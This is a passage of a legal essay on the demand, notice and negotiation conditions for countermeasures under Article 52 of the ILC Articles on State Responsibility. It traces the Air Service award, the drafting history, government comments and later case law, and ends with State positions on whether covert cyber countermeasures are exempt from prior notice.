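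The dispute before the tribunal had itself escalated. Pan Am had ignored the French refusal, the police had turned its aircraft back, and the Board had responded with its orders. Earlier talks might have prevented this. In October 1977 Pan Am had proposed broader changes to its services, and no consultation seems to have followed France's refusal. Its 1978 request was narrower and was based on temporary technical reasons, so France might have approved it for a limited period. The arbitrators also noted that in more than thirty years the two governments had apparently never discussed changes of gauge in third countries.

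### How far the award supports Article 52

The Commission presents Article 52 as building on this award, and that claim is fair for the offer to negotiate. The commentary cites paragraph 91, where the tribunal called for a genuine effort at settlement and gave weight to the American offer of arbitration. But the arbitrators were advising States on how to behave, and they did not say that the American measures would have been unlawful without the offer.

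The award gives much weaker support to the requirement of a prior demand. The commentary states that the tribunal stressed this requirement, and cites paragraphs 85 to 87. Those paragraphs concern the possible duty not to aggravate a dispute and the forms a duty to negotiate can take. They do not mention a demand for cessation or reparation.

Paragraph 17 of the United Nations text mentions a formal request, but the tribunal was summarising France's argument there and never ruled on the point. It decided in favour of the United States, whose embassy had asked France on 22 March to reconsider. The tribunal could have reached that result either because no demand was necessary or because the embassy's request counted as one. Although the citation is faulty, the requirement still stands, because the International Court of Justice expressly listed a demand as a condition in its judgment on the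 Danube dams.

The award is relevant to notice of the decision only for its facts. France had six weeks' warning of the Los Angeles ban, but the arbitrators did not cite this as a reason for approving the ban or discuss how much warning a State should receive. The United States had given less warning of its first order, which the Board issued five days after the offer of arbitration. The award records no earlier announcement of that order.

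That matters only if the order of 9 May was itself a countermeasure. The United States pointed out that American airlines routinely had to file their schedules with the French authorities. If making French airlines do the same breached no obligation, the order was either retorsion or a lawful preparation for the ban. The International Court of Justice later made a similar distinction between building Variant C and using it to divert the Danube.

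The second order would probably satisfy Article 52, which the Commission completed 23 years later. The embassy's request of 22 March would serve as the demand, the order of 31 May as the notice, and the proposal to arbitrate as the offer to negotiate. *Retaliation or Arbitration—or Both?* explains that a treaty clause of this kind commits the parties to arbitration in principle, but they still have to negotiate the choice of arbitrators, the questions and the timetable.

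It would be hard to argue that the French government did not know of the Board's order, even though it was directed at Air France, because French and American legal experts met in Washington the next day. A State can avoid this argument by writing to the other government directly.

### What the notice and the offer must contain

Article 52 refers only to a "decision". It does not expressly require the injured State to describe the countermeasure, give its date or explain how it will work. On a literal reading, A could give notice in a single sentence informing B that it has decided to take countermeasures over the airport closure.

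The commentary gives some reason to ask for more. Under it, the target is expected to reconsider its position in the face of the *proposed* countermeasures, which a government cannot do properly if it has no means of estimating what it would lose. B would treat the suspension of three flights a week very differently from the closure of every airport in A. The better reading is therefore that A should indicate the kind of measure it plans and roughly how large it will be. This reading rests on the purpose of notice, though, and a State that relied on the bare wording would have a respectable case.

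Disclosure also lets the target object to an excessive measure before it causes any harm. When France complained to the tribunal that the Los Angeles ban was disproportionate, the United States replied that the French airlines had failed to challenge the ban's scope before the Board when they had the opportunity. A government that had received only the one-sentence notice could not have challenged the measure's scope.

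The drawback of an informative notice is that the target can use it to protect itself. The Commission knew this and exempted certain urgent measures from the notice requirement. It did not suggest that a State could send a vague notice instead. This may imply that an ordinary notice should be informative, but the inference is not strong, because even a vague warning might lead a nervous government to move its money abroad.

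The case for requiring a date is weaker, because B can reconsider without knowing the exact day, as long as it understands that its time is limited. A date is still useful. The deadline of 12 July gave the French and American negotiators something to work towards, and Czechoslovakia also announced when it would start to divert the Danube. A date also keeps a notice from becoming outdated. Suppose A announces countermeasures in January, B reopens half of its airports in March, and A closes its own airports in December. A's decision in December responds to a different situation from the one it described in January, so A would be wise to send a new notice.

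The case for requiring A to reveal its method is the weakest. B can decide whether to readmit A's airline without knowing which officials will turn back B's aircraft, or at which gate. Neither the Article nor the commentary mentions methods. A can therefore give valid notice that it will act without disclosing operational details, though preferably with some indication of what B stands to lose.

A should also state what would end the measure, although Article 52 does not require this. The Board's second order was to last only while Pan Am could not fly its service, but the arbitrators were still unsure whether the United States wanted equal treatment, a faster settlement, or an example that other countries would notice. They found it understandable that France might have misread the American intentions. If A writes that its airports will stay closed "until you readmit our airline", B knows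 how to end the measure, and a tribunal can later see that A was applying pressure and not punishing B.

American administrative procedure may explain the openness of the American orders better than any sense of international duty does. In 1979 Congress wrote a similar power into statute, allowing the Board to impose retaliatory measures summarily and without a hearing, subject to the President's approval. A Senate committee cited the award as confirming that proportional countermeasures were lawful, and believed that an effective power to retaliate deterred other governments from restricting American airlines.

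The Article requires an offer to negotiate but sets no agenda or deadline for the talks. Giorgio Gaja, who chaired the Commission's Drafting Committee in 2000, reported that the committee did not consider the duty excessively burdensome, according to the United Nations' *Summary records of the second part of the fifty-second session*. The tribunal's phrase "genuine effort" is still a useful guide. If A agreed to talk only after B had reopened its airports and paid in full, B would have nothing left to negotiate, and the offer would look like a second demand. A may still hold a firm position once talks begin. France blamed American rigidity for the shortness of the 1978 consultations, but the tribunal found that the United States had not breached its duties to negotiate.

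Suppose that A and B have already talked for a year without result. Under the commentary, A does not have to repeat its demand in that case, but this exception does not cover the offer to negotiate. A should therefore say in its notice that it is still willing to negotiate. A loses almost nothing by doing so, and B may be more flexible once it knows about the countermeasures.

### Urgent countermeasures

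Article 52(2) lifts the duties of notice and negotiation for urgent measures such as freezing bank accounts. It protects both the injured State's rights in the dispute and its right to take countermeasures. According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2646th meeting* (2000), James Crawford, who guided the final stage of the Commission's work on the Articles, gave the example of a State that immediately forbids the removal of assets from its territory and seizes control of them only later, as a more substantial countermeasure. Some members of the Drafting Committee opposed the exception because they doubted that anyone could reliably tell urgent measures from ordinary ones. The injured State must still make its demand first, as Gaja explained when he presented an earlier version of the exception. The demand need not mention countermeasures, and the freeze may follow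 it quickly, which reduces the risk that the other State will empty its accounts in response.

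## How far these duties bind States that never agreed to them

No treaty in force contains Article 52, so a State that skips one of its steps breaks the law only if custom requires that step. Custom binds even States that never agreed to it, except perhaps those that persistently objected while the rule was forming. The demand, the notice of decision and the offer to negotiate in Article 52 have different origins, and custom may require one but not the others.

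### The drafts of 1996, 2000 and 2001

The Commission's 1996 draft tied countermeasures closely to dispute settlement. An injured State had to negotiate first, although it could take "interim measures of protection" in the meantime. Once it took countermeasures, the target State could force it into binding arbitration. The draft did not require the injured State to give notice of its decision to take countermeasures. It did not separately require a demand either, but it assumed that the injured State had made one.

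In 1997 Crawford became special rapporteur, the member who prepares the Commission's drafts on a topic. According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2645th meeting* (2000), he and most other members found it indefensible that the target of countermeasures could force arbitration when the injured State had no matching right. If B shut out A's airline, A could not compel B to arbitrate, but B could compel A once A retaliated. James Kateka, a Tanzanian member, answered that the Commission could give both States the right. Crawford would have welcomed compulsory jurisdiction but did not expect governments to accept it.

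In July 2000 Crawford proposed a replacement that drew heavily on French suggestions. The injured State would make its demand, announce the countermeasures it intended to take and agree to negotiate. It could take provisional measures at once, and full countermeasures if the talks failed within a reasonable time.

The Drafting Committee turned this into a new text by August. Article 53(4) of that text, printed in the International Law Commission's report on the session, barred an injured State from taking any countermeasures except urgent, provisional ones while talks continued in good faith and without undue delay. The ban was never more than a proposal, because the Commission took note of the text that summer without adopting it.

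| | 1996 draft | 2000 draft | 2001 Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Assumed, but not a separate duty | Required before countermeasures | Required before countermeasures |
| Notice of decision | No duty | Required, with no express deadline | Required before countermeasures |
| Negotiation | Required before full countermeasures | Offer required; no ordinary countermeasures during good-faith talks | Offer required before countermeasures |
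| Exception | Interim measures of protection | Provisional and urgent countermeasures | Urgent countermeasures |
| Dispute settlement | Target could force binding arbitration | No machinery | No machinery |

The International Law Commission dropped the ban in 2001 as part of a compromise that saved the chapter on countermeasures, which some governments wanted to replace with a single article. The compromise also removed the category of provisional countermeasures and an article that would have let other States take countermeasures on an injured State's behalf. The Commission's *Summary record of the 2710th meeting* (2001) shows that the members left dispute settlement to a possible treaty conference, which States have not convened.

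The Commission made one rule stricter at the same time. In the 2000 text, the word "before" applied only to the demand. In the final version, the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), it applies to the demand, the notice and the offer to negotiate. Peter Tomka, who chaired the Drafting Committee that year, pointed out the change in a statement published by the United Nations. A State could now take countermeasures during talks, but it could no longer argue that it was allowed to announce its decision to take them afterwards.

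### What the Commission's members thought the law was

Members of the Commission sit as individual experts, and the records of their debates show which duties they regarded as existing law. The duty to make a prior demand met little opposition. Crawford introduced it as generally agreed, and Robert Rosenstock, the American member, accepted it.

In the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2647th meeting* (2000), Gaja inferred from the Danube judgment that some time had to pass between the demand and the countermeasure. Rosenstock replied that customary law required no waiting period and that a State could act once it had made its demand. Gaja then said only that nothing prevented the Commission from including a waiting period, so that a State would not face sudden action before it knew of the claim.

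Notice of the decision had much weaker backing. Gaja thought that telling the target exactly which measures were coming might be counterproductive. Crawford accepted the criticism and did not object to deleting the requirement, which he had included because it was part of the French compromise. Sreenivasa Rao, an Indian member, wanted to keep it, partly because it might help the target focus on the injured State's main grievances. Neither Crawford nor Rao cited a case or State practice that required notice. The Drafting Committee kept the duty but reworded it, so that a State must announce "any decision to take countermeasures" but not the measures themselves. The change supports the view that a valid notice need not reveal the method.

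According to the International Law Commission's record of the debate, Alain Pellet, a French member, considered prior negotiation the main achievement of the 1996 draft and firmly opposed a shorter alternative that left it out. He wanted to reorder the steps so that the demand came first, then negotiation, then notice. Bruno Simma wanted the injured State to "offer" to negotiate instead of "agree" to, because "agree" might suggest that the two States were bound by an agreement to negotiate. The Commission adopted his wording, which made the duty lighter because a State can make an offer without the other State's cooperation.

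Igor Lukashuk, the Russian member, thought even the slightest of Crawford's limits were idealistic compared with State practice. He said that if governments approved a minimum of them, it would be an important step in the progressive development of international law. The Commission uses "progressive development" to mean proposing new law rather than codifying existing law.

The argument resumed in May 2001, after the Drafting Committee had removed the ban on taking countermeasures while negotiations were under way. According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2683rd meeting* (2001), Maurice Kamto, a Cameroonian member, found the removal unacceptable. Constantin Economides, from Greece, objected that it placed unlimited confidence in a State that might merely be alleging an injury.

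Tomka, who had been Slovakia's agent in the Danube case, answered that the case law was against them. The diversion of the river had continued while the two governments negotiated and litigated, and the International Court of Justice had not rejected the countermeasures defence on that ground. "One might dream of a better world," Tomka said, but the article reflected customary law.

His evidence shows only that custom does not forbid countermeasures during talks, which justifies removing the ban, but not that custom requires a State to announce its decision or offer talks beforehand. Rosenstock told the same meeting that the chapter was stricter than established law. John Dugard, from South Africa, thought that most of it codified existing law and some of it developed the law, but he did not say which parts did which.

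### What governments told the Commission

What governments believe counts for more than what the Commission's members believe, because States make customary law. Crawford (2001), in *Fourth report on State responsibility*, set out the governments' written comments on the 2000 text in a table. Those who said that parts of the procedure went beyond existing law had different targets:

- **Britain** rejected the demand, the notice, the offer and the ban on acting during talks.
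- **The United States** rejected the notice, the offer and the ban, but not the demand.
- **Slovakia** rejected the ban, but not the demand, the notice or the offer.

All three also denied that existing law required a State to suspend its countermeasures once the dispute was before a court or tribunal. Japan disagreed with the duty to offer negotiations. Britain, Japan and the United States preferred a single expanded article to a detailed chapter.

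The United States had already made this objection in its *Draft Articles on State Responsibility* (1997), which said that the countermeasures sections proposed new rules instead of codifying custom. Its acceptance of the demand requirement is therefore good evidence that the requirement was already custom, because the United States was looking for rules that exceeded existing law and did not count this one among them. Britain's rejection of the requirement is harder to explain, since the International Court of Justice had listed it as a condition for countermeasures only four years earlier.

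Other governments wanted tighter limits. South Korea asked for a narrower exception for urgent measures, to prevent abuse. Austria wanted States to wait until requests had produced no result before taking countermeasures over the gravest breaches. These comments are weak evidence of custom, because a government can favour a duty without believing it already exists. Mexico opposed the whole chapter, but because it thought regulating countermeasures would tend to legitimise them, so its opposition does not help a State that wants to act without notice.

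In response to the objections, the Commission removed the ban on countermeasures during talks. It kept the duties to give notice, offer to negotiate and suspend countermeasures, which Britain and the United States had said were not law. The United States neither repeated nor withdrew its objection in its 2025 statement, which named no Articles.

### Courts and tribunals since 2001

Several defendants have pleaded countermeasures since 2001, but the leading cases were not decided on a missing demand, notice or offer. They therefore did not settle whether these duties bind States that never agreed to them.

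The International Court of Justice came closest to ruling on this question in 2011, in a case between Greece and what is now North Macedonia. Greece had promised in a 1995 Interim Accord not to object if its neighbour applied to join international organisations under a provisional name, but it objected at NATO's Bucharest summit in 2008. It argued, as a fallback, that its objection was a countermeasure against its neighbour's own breaches of the accord. The neighbour replied that Greece had given no notice, that the ILC Articles required it, and that the Articles reflected customary law.

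The Court reported this argument but did not rule on it. It found that Greece's neighbour had broken the accord only once, by using a prohibited symbol. That use had ended in 2004, and the Court was not persuaded that Greece had objected in 2008 in order to stop it. The defence failed on those grounds, so the status of the notice requirement remained open.

The Court said even less in 2020. In 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft, and Qatar complained to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. The four States argued that the closures were countermeasures against Qatar's breaches of other agreements, and that an aviation body had no power to judge such a dispute. The Court held that a respondent's plan to plead countermeasures does not deprive the Council of jurisdiction. It did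 not discuss whether the four States had made a demand, given notice or offered talks.

The Court did examine negotiation, but for a different reason. The aviation convention lets a State take a disagreement to the Council only if the parties cannot settle it by negotiation, and the Court held that Qatar had made a genuine attempt to negotiate. This condition came from the treaty and applied to Qatar as the State bringing the complaint, so the ruling is not authority on what a State must do before taking countermeasures.

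A decision on the merits could have produced a useful ruling on the prior demand requirement. The four States closed their airspace more than two weeks before they gave Qatar their list of thirteen demands, so they would have had to show that earlier complaints, going back to the agreements of 2013 and 2014, met the requirement. The governments reconciled in January 2021, before the Council had decided the point.

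Investment tribunals had three opportunities to consider these duties in disputes between Mexico and American companies. From 2002 Mexico charged a 20 per cent tax on soft drinks that contained any sweetener other than cane sugar. American producers of high-fructose corn syrup claimed compensation for the tax under the North American Free Trade Agreement. Mexico called the tax a countermeasure, saying that the United States had restricted imports of Mexican sugar and then blocked the panel that should have heard Mexico's complaint.

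In 2007 the tribunal in the Archer Daniels Midland and Tate & Lyle case accepted that countermeasures could in principle be a defence against an investor's claim. It rejected Mexico's defence because its tax was meant to protect the Mexican sugar industry, not to make the United States comply, and because the tax was disproportionate. The tribunals in *Corn Products* (2008) and *Cargill* (2009) held that a countermeasure against the United States could not excuse a breach of obligations that protected the investors. None of the three tribunals ruled on the procedural duties. Mexico might well have satisfied the duty to make a prior demand, because it had pursued its sugar complaint for years before it introduced the tax.

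The International Court of Justice drew on the ILC Articles again in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The Court addressed the wrongdoer's duties to stop the wrongful act and make reparation, but did not settle what an injured State must do before taking countermeasures.

These decisions do not weaken the duty to make a prior demand, which the Danube judgment already supported. But they did not clearly confirm Article 52's requirements to give notice and offer to negotiate, even though these were the cases in which the article might have mattered most. A State also could not infer from them that it may ignore those steps, because each tribunal had a simpler reason for rejecting the defence or not reaching it.

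### The effect of leaving out a step

Suppose A sends B a proper demand over the airport closure and B refuses. A then closes its own airports to B's airline without giving notice or offering talks, and the airline loses ten million dollars. If skipping those steps makes A's closure unlawful, A must compensate B for the loss, and B may take countermeasures of its own. If skipping them is only a separate procedural breach, A's closure remains lawful, and A may have to do no more than acknowledge that it should have given notice and offered talks first.

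The wording of the Articles favours the harsher result. Article 22 excuses a countermeasure only if it is taken "in accordance with" the chapter that includes Article 52. In the 2000 draft, the same provision referred to "the conditions set out" in the chapter's articles, and Tomka described the new wording as a minor drafting change. Article 52 is titled "Conditions relating to resort to countermeasures". The case law on the demand supports the same result. The *Naulilaa* arbitrators called the missing demand a decisive reason for rejecting Germany's defence, and the International Court of Justice treated the demand as necessary for a countermeasure to be justifiable.

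Two judgments from other areas of law support the milder result. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that customary law did not make reporting to the Security Council a condition of lawful self-defence, although a State's failure to report might suggest that it did not believe it was defending itself. In the *Pulp Mills* case (2010), Uruguay had authorised two mills on a river it shared with Argentina without first giving the information and holding the negotiations that a treaty required. The Court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations but not its environmental ones. It treated the finding of breach as sufficient redress and did not order Uruguay to dismantle the mill that had been built.

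By analogy, a court could ask whether A's closure was a proportionate response to a real breach, and consider the missing letter separately. That would avoid a harsh outcome in cases where the letter would have changed nothing. For example, if B's government had publicly sworn never to readmit A's airline, it would seem odd for B to recover its entire loss because A had not formally announced its decision.

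Neither analogy fits well. A State reports self-defence to the Security Council after it has acted, whereas the steps in Article 52 give the target a last chance to comply before it suffers any harm. Uruguay needed no excuse for building its mill, because the mill met the environmental standards. State A has closed its airports in breach of a treaty, and its only defence is the law of countermeasures, so it cannot easily treat the terms of that defence as secondary.

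The milder view also needs a legal source for the separate duty to give notice. The ILC Articles are not a treaty, so A cannot breach Article 52 itself. A court could find a separate breach only if customary law imposed that duty, and the evidence for such a duty is weaker than the evidence that notice is a condition of lawful countermeasures. If custom contains neither the duty nor the condition, A has done nothing wrong by not giving notice.

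Giving notice late may still reduce a State's liability. Article 22 excuses a measure "if and to the extent that" it is a proper countermeasure. If A announced its decision and offered talks a week after closing its airports, a tribunal could hold it liable for the first week and accept the closure from then on. No court has decided this, and B could argue that late notice cannot satisfy a duty that applies "before" countermeasures are taken.

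In any case, an omission by A does not release B from its obligations. According to the International Law Commission's records, the duty to make reparation arises as soon as a State commits a wrongful act and does not depend on notice of a claim. B would still have to reopen its airports and pay for the flights it had stopped.

### How firmly each duty binds

Customary law requires a State to make a demand before taking countermeasures, and support for this rule is strong. The Danube judgment lists the demand as a condition, Crawford found general agreement on it, and even the United States did not contest it in 2001. Britain's objection is the main evidence against it. A State that makes no demand will probably lose the whole countermeasures defence, unless it had already raised its claim with the other State in earlier exchanges.

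Custom may be less strict than Article 52 about the form a claim must take. In 2001 the Drafting Committee considered a claim a relatively formal step, and did not regard a reminder or even a protest as enough by itself. The Court had asked only whether the injured State had called on the wrongdoer to stop or to make reparation. A firm oral request that identified the breach might therefore satisfy custom even if it did not meet the Committee's standard.

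Judging by the drafting history and the cases, customary law probably does not require a State to give notice of its decision to take countermeasures. Britain and the United States said in 2001 that it did not, the drafter of the requirement was willing to drop it, and the leading decisions neither required notice nor excused its absence. A State claiming to be a persistent objector would need to have kept objecting, and one set of written comments would not be enough.

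A State that skips the notice still takes a considerable risk. Because courts already rely on the Articles, a tribunal might apply Article 52 as a whole without asking where each part came from, and the text would then give it good grounds to hold the entire measure unlawful. Even a tribunal that did not consider notice obligatory might treat the lack of it as a sign that the State wanted to punish its opponent, since a target can hardly yield to a threat it did not know about.

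The case that custom requires an offer to negotiate is somewhat stronger, but that duty isn't settled custom either. The *Air Service* tribunal gave weight to the American offer of arbitration, and Judge Vereshchetin treated prior negotiation as an obligation. But Britain and the United States denied that existing law required an offer, and Japan opposed including it. The UN Charter's general duty to seek a peaceful settlement does not expressly require an offer of talks before every countermeasure.

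For the offer to negotiate, it is therefore easier to defend the view that a failure is a separate and smaller breach, because the Charter imposes a duty that exists apart from the law of countermeasures. If A made no formal offer but met B as soon as B proposed talks, a tribunal would have little reason to condemn the whole airport closure. If A refused every proposal to talk, it could breach the Charter, and it would struggle to persuade a tribunal that it had closed its airports to reach a settlement.

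## Whether secret cyber operations are exempt from notice

Suppose hackers working for Country B's army have broken into the computers of Country A's tax authority and are deleting its records. A finds a flaw in the server the hackers are using and wants to exploit it to shut the server down. If A announces this first, B can repair the flaw or move its hackers to another machine within minutes. Several governments have therefore claimed that a State may take some cyber countermeasures without warning, and a few think it may even skip the prior demand.

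Article 52(2) already exempts urgent countermeasures from the duties to give notice and offer to negotiate. Some newer claims go further by basing the exemption on secrecy instead of urgency, or by extending it to the demand.

### What governments have said

Since 2016, governments have explained in speeches and position papers how they think international law applies to cyber operations. The Cyber Law Toolkit, an online reference work, collects the relevant views under the heading *Countermeasures*. The table sets out those that deal with procedure, along with *Colombia's National Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (2025), by the country's foreign ministry.

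| State and date | Demand | Notice of decision | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2016 | Keeps it, generally | Silent | None stated; adequacy of a demand depends on the case |
| United Kingdom, 2018 | Silent | Not always a duty | Response to a covert cyber intrusion |
| France, 2019 | Unclear | Keeps it | Need to protect its rights, in certain circumstances |
| Netherlands, 2019 | Must invoke responsibility | Keeps it in principle | Need for immediate action, which lifts the notice |
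| Finland, 2020 | Silent | Silent | Some procedural rules may need adjustment |
| Israel, 2020 | Silent | No absolute duty | Advance warning would often defeat the measure |
| Italy, 2021 | Keeps it, generally | Keeps it, generally | Need for immediate action, which seems to lift both |
| Norway, 2021 | Keeps it | Keeps it | Risk to sensitive methods or to the measure's effect |
| Switzerland, 2021 | Keeps it in principle | Keeps it in principle | Need for an immediate response, which seems to lift both |
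| United Kingdom, 2021 | Not always a duty | Not always a duty | Covert intrusion, or a response that depends on covert cyber capabilities |
| United States, 2021 | Keeps it, generally | Silent | Urgency, which lifts the demand |
| Canada, 2022 | Silent | Scope still unsettled | None stated |
| Sweden, 2022 | Silent | Keeps it | Urgency |
| Costa Rica, 2023 | Keeps it | Keeps it | Any step that would defeat the measure's purpose |
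| Denmark, 2023 | Silent | Keeps it, generally | Cases where compliance is not feasible |
| Austria, 2024 | Keeps it | Keeps it | Urgency, which lifts the notice |
| Czechia, 2024 | Keeps it | Keeps it | Urgency, which lifts the notice |
| Colombia, 2025 | Silent | Silent | None stated; encourages direct dialogue first |

Austria and Czechia stay closest to Article 52. Switzerland is stricter in one respect, because it expects a State to announce the measures it plans, a requirement that the Commission's Drafting Committee removed in 2000. Norway uses "notification" both for telling the other State about the violation and for telling it about the coming countermeasure. Its exception could therefore cover the demand as well as the notice, though Norway doesn't say so.

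Costa Rica wrote its paper a year after ransomware paralysed its tax and customs systems and cut doctors off from patients' records. It regards the demand, the notice and the offer to negotiate as requirements of customary law, but would excuse a State from any of them when compliance would defeat the purpose of the countermeasure. In *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, a study for the London institute Chatham House, Dias (2024) lists five States that would not require a demand in exceptional cases: Costa Rica, Britain, Italy, Switzerland and the United States.

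Ten more governments in the Toolkit's collection accept countermeasures but mention neither a demand nor a notice: Australia, Estonia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, New Zealand, Poland, Romania, Russia and Singapore. Germany adds that the usual conditions generally apply in cyberspace too.

More states issued statements around the last session of a UN working group in July 2025, including South Korea, whose Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) announced its position on 7 July. According to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*, South Korea accepts lawful countermeasures in cyberspace and thinks anonymity puts the injured State at a disadvantage. CADE reports nothing about demand or notice from South Korea, Thailand or New Zealand. It does report that New Zealand does not read territorial sovereignty as forbidding necessary defensive measures with minimally destructive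 effects. On that view, some operations would breach no obligation and so would need neither an excuse nor a warning.

### Britain's two exemptions

In May 2018 Jeremy Wright, then Britain's Attorney General, praised the Commission's work on countermeasures but said that Britain disagreed with it on one point. Britain did not accept that it always had to notify the hostile State before responding to a covert cyber intrusion. Wright argued that it would be wrong for the law to make a country expose highly sensitive capabilities to defend itself, in cyberspace "as in any other arena".

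A written statement by the UK government in June 2021 extended this exemption. It described prior notice as including a call on the responsible State to comply, so the exemption now covered that demand too. It also said Britain might owe no prior notice when its own countermeasure depended on covert cyber capabilities, as well as when it was responding to a covert intrusion.

The second ground is very wide, because the same statement allows cyber countermeasures against wrongs that have nothing to do with computers. Suppose B openly closes its airports to A's airline. A has no secret intrusion to deal with and could easily write to B. A would have to make a demand before closing its own airports in response, but it could avoid that requirement by choosing to secretly disrupt B's customs computers instead.

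The British text allows a State to act without notice only where this is necessary and proportionate to the purpose of inducing compliance in the circumstances. In the airport case, A would have to explain why it needed a secret operation at all, and how B was supposed to comply with a request it had never received. If the test were read strictly, States could rarely rely on the second ground. But A would judge for itself whether it met the test, and nobody else could check that judgment until the operation became known.

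Britain has nevertheless moved towards the Commission's position since 2001, when Britain rejected any requirement to make a demand, give notice or offer to negotiate. Its statement that States need not give prior notice "in all circumstances" implies that they must do so in some.

### The United States and Israel

The United States has put more weight on the prior demand. Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2016 that the law generally requires one. He said that whether a particular demand was sufficient would depend on the circumstances and on the purpose of the requirement, which is to tell the responsible State about the claim and give it a chance to respond.

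In 2021 the United States repeated this but lifted the demand for a State that needs to take urgent countermeasures to preserve its rights. The wording of this exception comes almost directly from Article 52(2), which the Commission wrote to lift the notice and the offer to negotiate, not the demand. Neither American statement mentions notice or an offer to negotiate, which fits what the United States told the Commission in 2001, when it accepted the demand but denied that the law required the other two.

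In March 2020, the U.S. Defense Department's general counsel, Paul Ney, said the "traditional view" required prior notice. He noted that States disagreed about whether secrecy or urgency could excuse a State from giving it, but did not take a side.

Israel did so that December, when Roy Schöndorf, its deputy attorney general, denied that there was any "absolute duty" to notify the responsible State before a cyber countermeasure. He cited Britain and the United States in support. Britain had taken that position. American statements on cyber operations had been more guarded, although the United States had long denied that general customary law required notice.

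Schöndorf contrasted cyber operations with trade disputes. A State can announce trade restrictions and still impose them if the other government doesn't reconsider, whereas a government that expects a cyber operation may be able to block it. The argument is sensible, but Schöndorf claimed only that a warning would "often" spoil the measure. He also denied only an absolute duty to give notice, so an ordinary duty with exceptions could still exist, and he did not say in the passage that a State may skip asking the other side to stop.

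### What a warning would give away

Governments that want an exemption fear that a warning would defeat the measure by revealing what the injured State can do and letting the target close off the access the operation needs. The size of that risk depends on what the warning contains. In the tax case, A could keep quiet about its method, its decision to act, or the whole grievance.

Article 52 does not require A to name the server it will target, so A can give notice without telling B where to look for the flaw it would need to repair. *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (2024), a joint paper by Chinese and European legal experts for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), finds no obligation even to specify the countermeasure. A could write that it will take countermeasures unless the intrusions stop by Friday. Since a State may answer hacking by non-cyber means, B would not know whether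 to expect a cyber operation, a freeze on its bank accounts or a closed airport.

Even this bare notice can hinder A's operation somewhat. B might take its most exposed machines offline over the weekend, or search them for intruders. If A has usable access to only one server, and B can guess which one, the notice could ruin the operation. A can then defend keeping its decision secret. Secrecy is harder to defend where A has several ways of responding, because B cannot guard against all of them.

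By contrast, a demand such as "Remove your hackers from our tax computers and pay for the lost records" reveals to B that A has discovered the intrusion. If B then withdraws in a hurry, the breach has stopped and the demand has worked. The difficulty arises when B instead moves its hackers to a new server and carries on. Dias answers that in an urgent case A may act immediately after making its demand. That protects the operation, though it leaves B almost no time to respond.

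A State that makes a demand also reveals less about its capabilities than Wright's argument suggests, because it has to identify the breach but need not explain how it traced the breach to the other State. Norway says that an injured State need not give a detailed technical account, and Canada, Czechia and Finland reject any general duty to disclose the evidence. Governments already make public accusations without disclosing all their evidence. In February 2018, Britain and the United States blamed Russia's military for the destructive NotPetya malware without revealing all they knew about its origin.

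Even the accusation can be dangerous. If A knows who attacked it only because an informant in B's defence ministry said so, a letter to B could get the informant killed. Exempting A from stating its grievance would make sense there, but that would not justify silence whenever A's response uses secret tools. The response will reveal something about those tools anyway, since B's engineers are likely to examine a server that has suddenly failed.

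Whether a warning defeats a countermeasure depends on how the countermeasure is meant to work. Shutting down the hackers' server stops the deletions whether or not B understands why the server failed. Article 49 refers to inducing the responsible State to comply, but Dias argues that a State may also secure compliance by such direct action. If that is right, surprise can be essential to a lawful countermeasure, and advance notice of it serves little purpose.

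Now suppose that the deletions have ended and A disables B's customs computers until B pays for the lost records. Surprise may help A get into the computers, but B will pay only if it learns who is responsible and what they want. The Chinese experts in the GCSP paper therefore insist that the target must be able to perceive even an urgent countermeasure, and that the State must give notice at the same time or promptly afterwards. Their European colleagues would let a State skip advance notice to protect sensitive methods, but they also expect it to notify the target later and end the measure when the urgency has passed.

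The speed of cyber operations is a weaker excuse for skipping notice than it first appears. Malware can do its damage in seconds, but a State must know who sent it before taking countermeasures, and a State that has spent weeks tracing an intrusion has usually had time to give notice. Finland pointed out that a State may be able to identify the culprit only after the operation is over. Ney thought the Defense Department would often not know in time whether an act was unlawful and which State was behind it, and concluded that countermeasures would then be unavailable.

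Attackers can also pose as someone else. Prior notice gives the accused State a chance to show that a third country's hackers only used its server as a relay, and the GCSP experts value notice partly because it can prevent such mistaken attribution.

### Experts on a special cyber rule

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an expert study of cyber operations law organised by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, keeps notice as the general rule. It excuses a State from giving notice if the State must act at once to protect its rights, or if notice would probably make the measure meaningless. Its example, a State that blocks online access to a bank account, resembles the Commission's. Michael Schmitt, who directed the project, has taken much the same position in his own writing.

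In 2020, Ashley Deeks, an American law professor, argued that States were beginning to develop a special rule (*lex specialis*) for cyber countermeasures that would depart from the Commission's general conditions. Dias lists Deeks among the scholars who doubt that a prior demand is an absolute requirement in cyberspace.

Dias herself thinks that the general law is flexible enough. On her reading, the demand requirement still applies but is easy to meet. A State could rely on an earlier condemnation of the same continuing breach, or on a collective one such as the UN General Assembly's 2022 resolution on Ukraine. That resolution is a strong example because it named Russia and demanded that it withdraw its forces. A vague complaint about "malicious activity" would be much harder to treat as a demand, particularly since the Drafting Committee thought in 2001 that even a protest might not be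 enough.

Dias also draws on a 1992 study by Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz, Crawford's predecessor as special rapporteur. In the great majority of recorded incidents, including urgent ones, the injured State had asked for compliance before taking countermeasures. Some States had frozen assets without a prior demand, but they were already in open disputes in which both sides had exchanged accusations and arguments, so a demand would have added nothing.

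Dias is more permissive than Article 52 on notice and negotiation. A State could omit both, even without urgency, if they would defeat the countermeasure and the chance of settling the dispute peacefully would remain. This would provide most of the exemption a secret cyber operation needs, but the test would apply equally to countermeasures involving a bank account or an airport.

The Chinese experts in the GCSP paper would offset any relaxation of prior notice with a stronger duty to seek a settlement. They propose that a State should always try some peaceful means first, even in an emergency, because it can always ask the other side to talk. A covert operation could hardly meet that condition unless the State sent some message beforehand.

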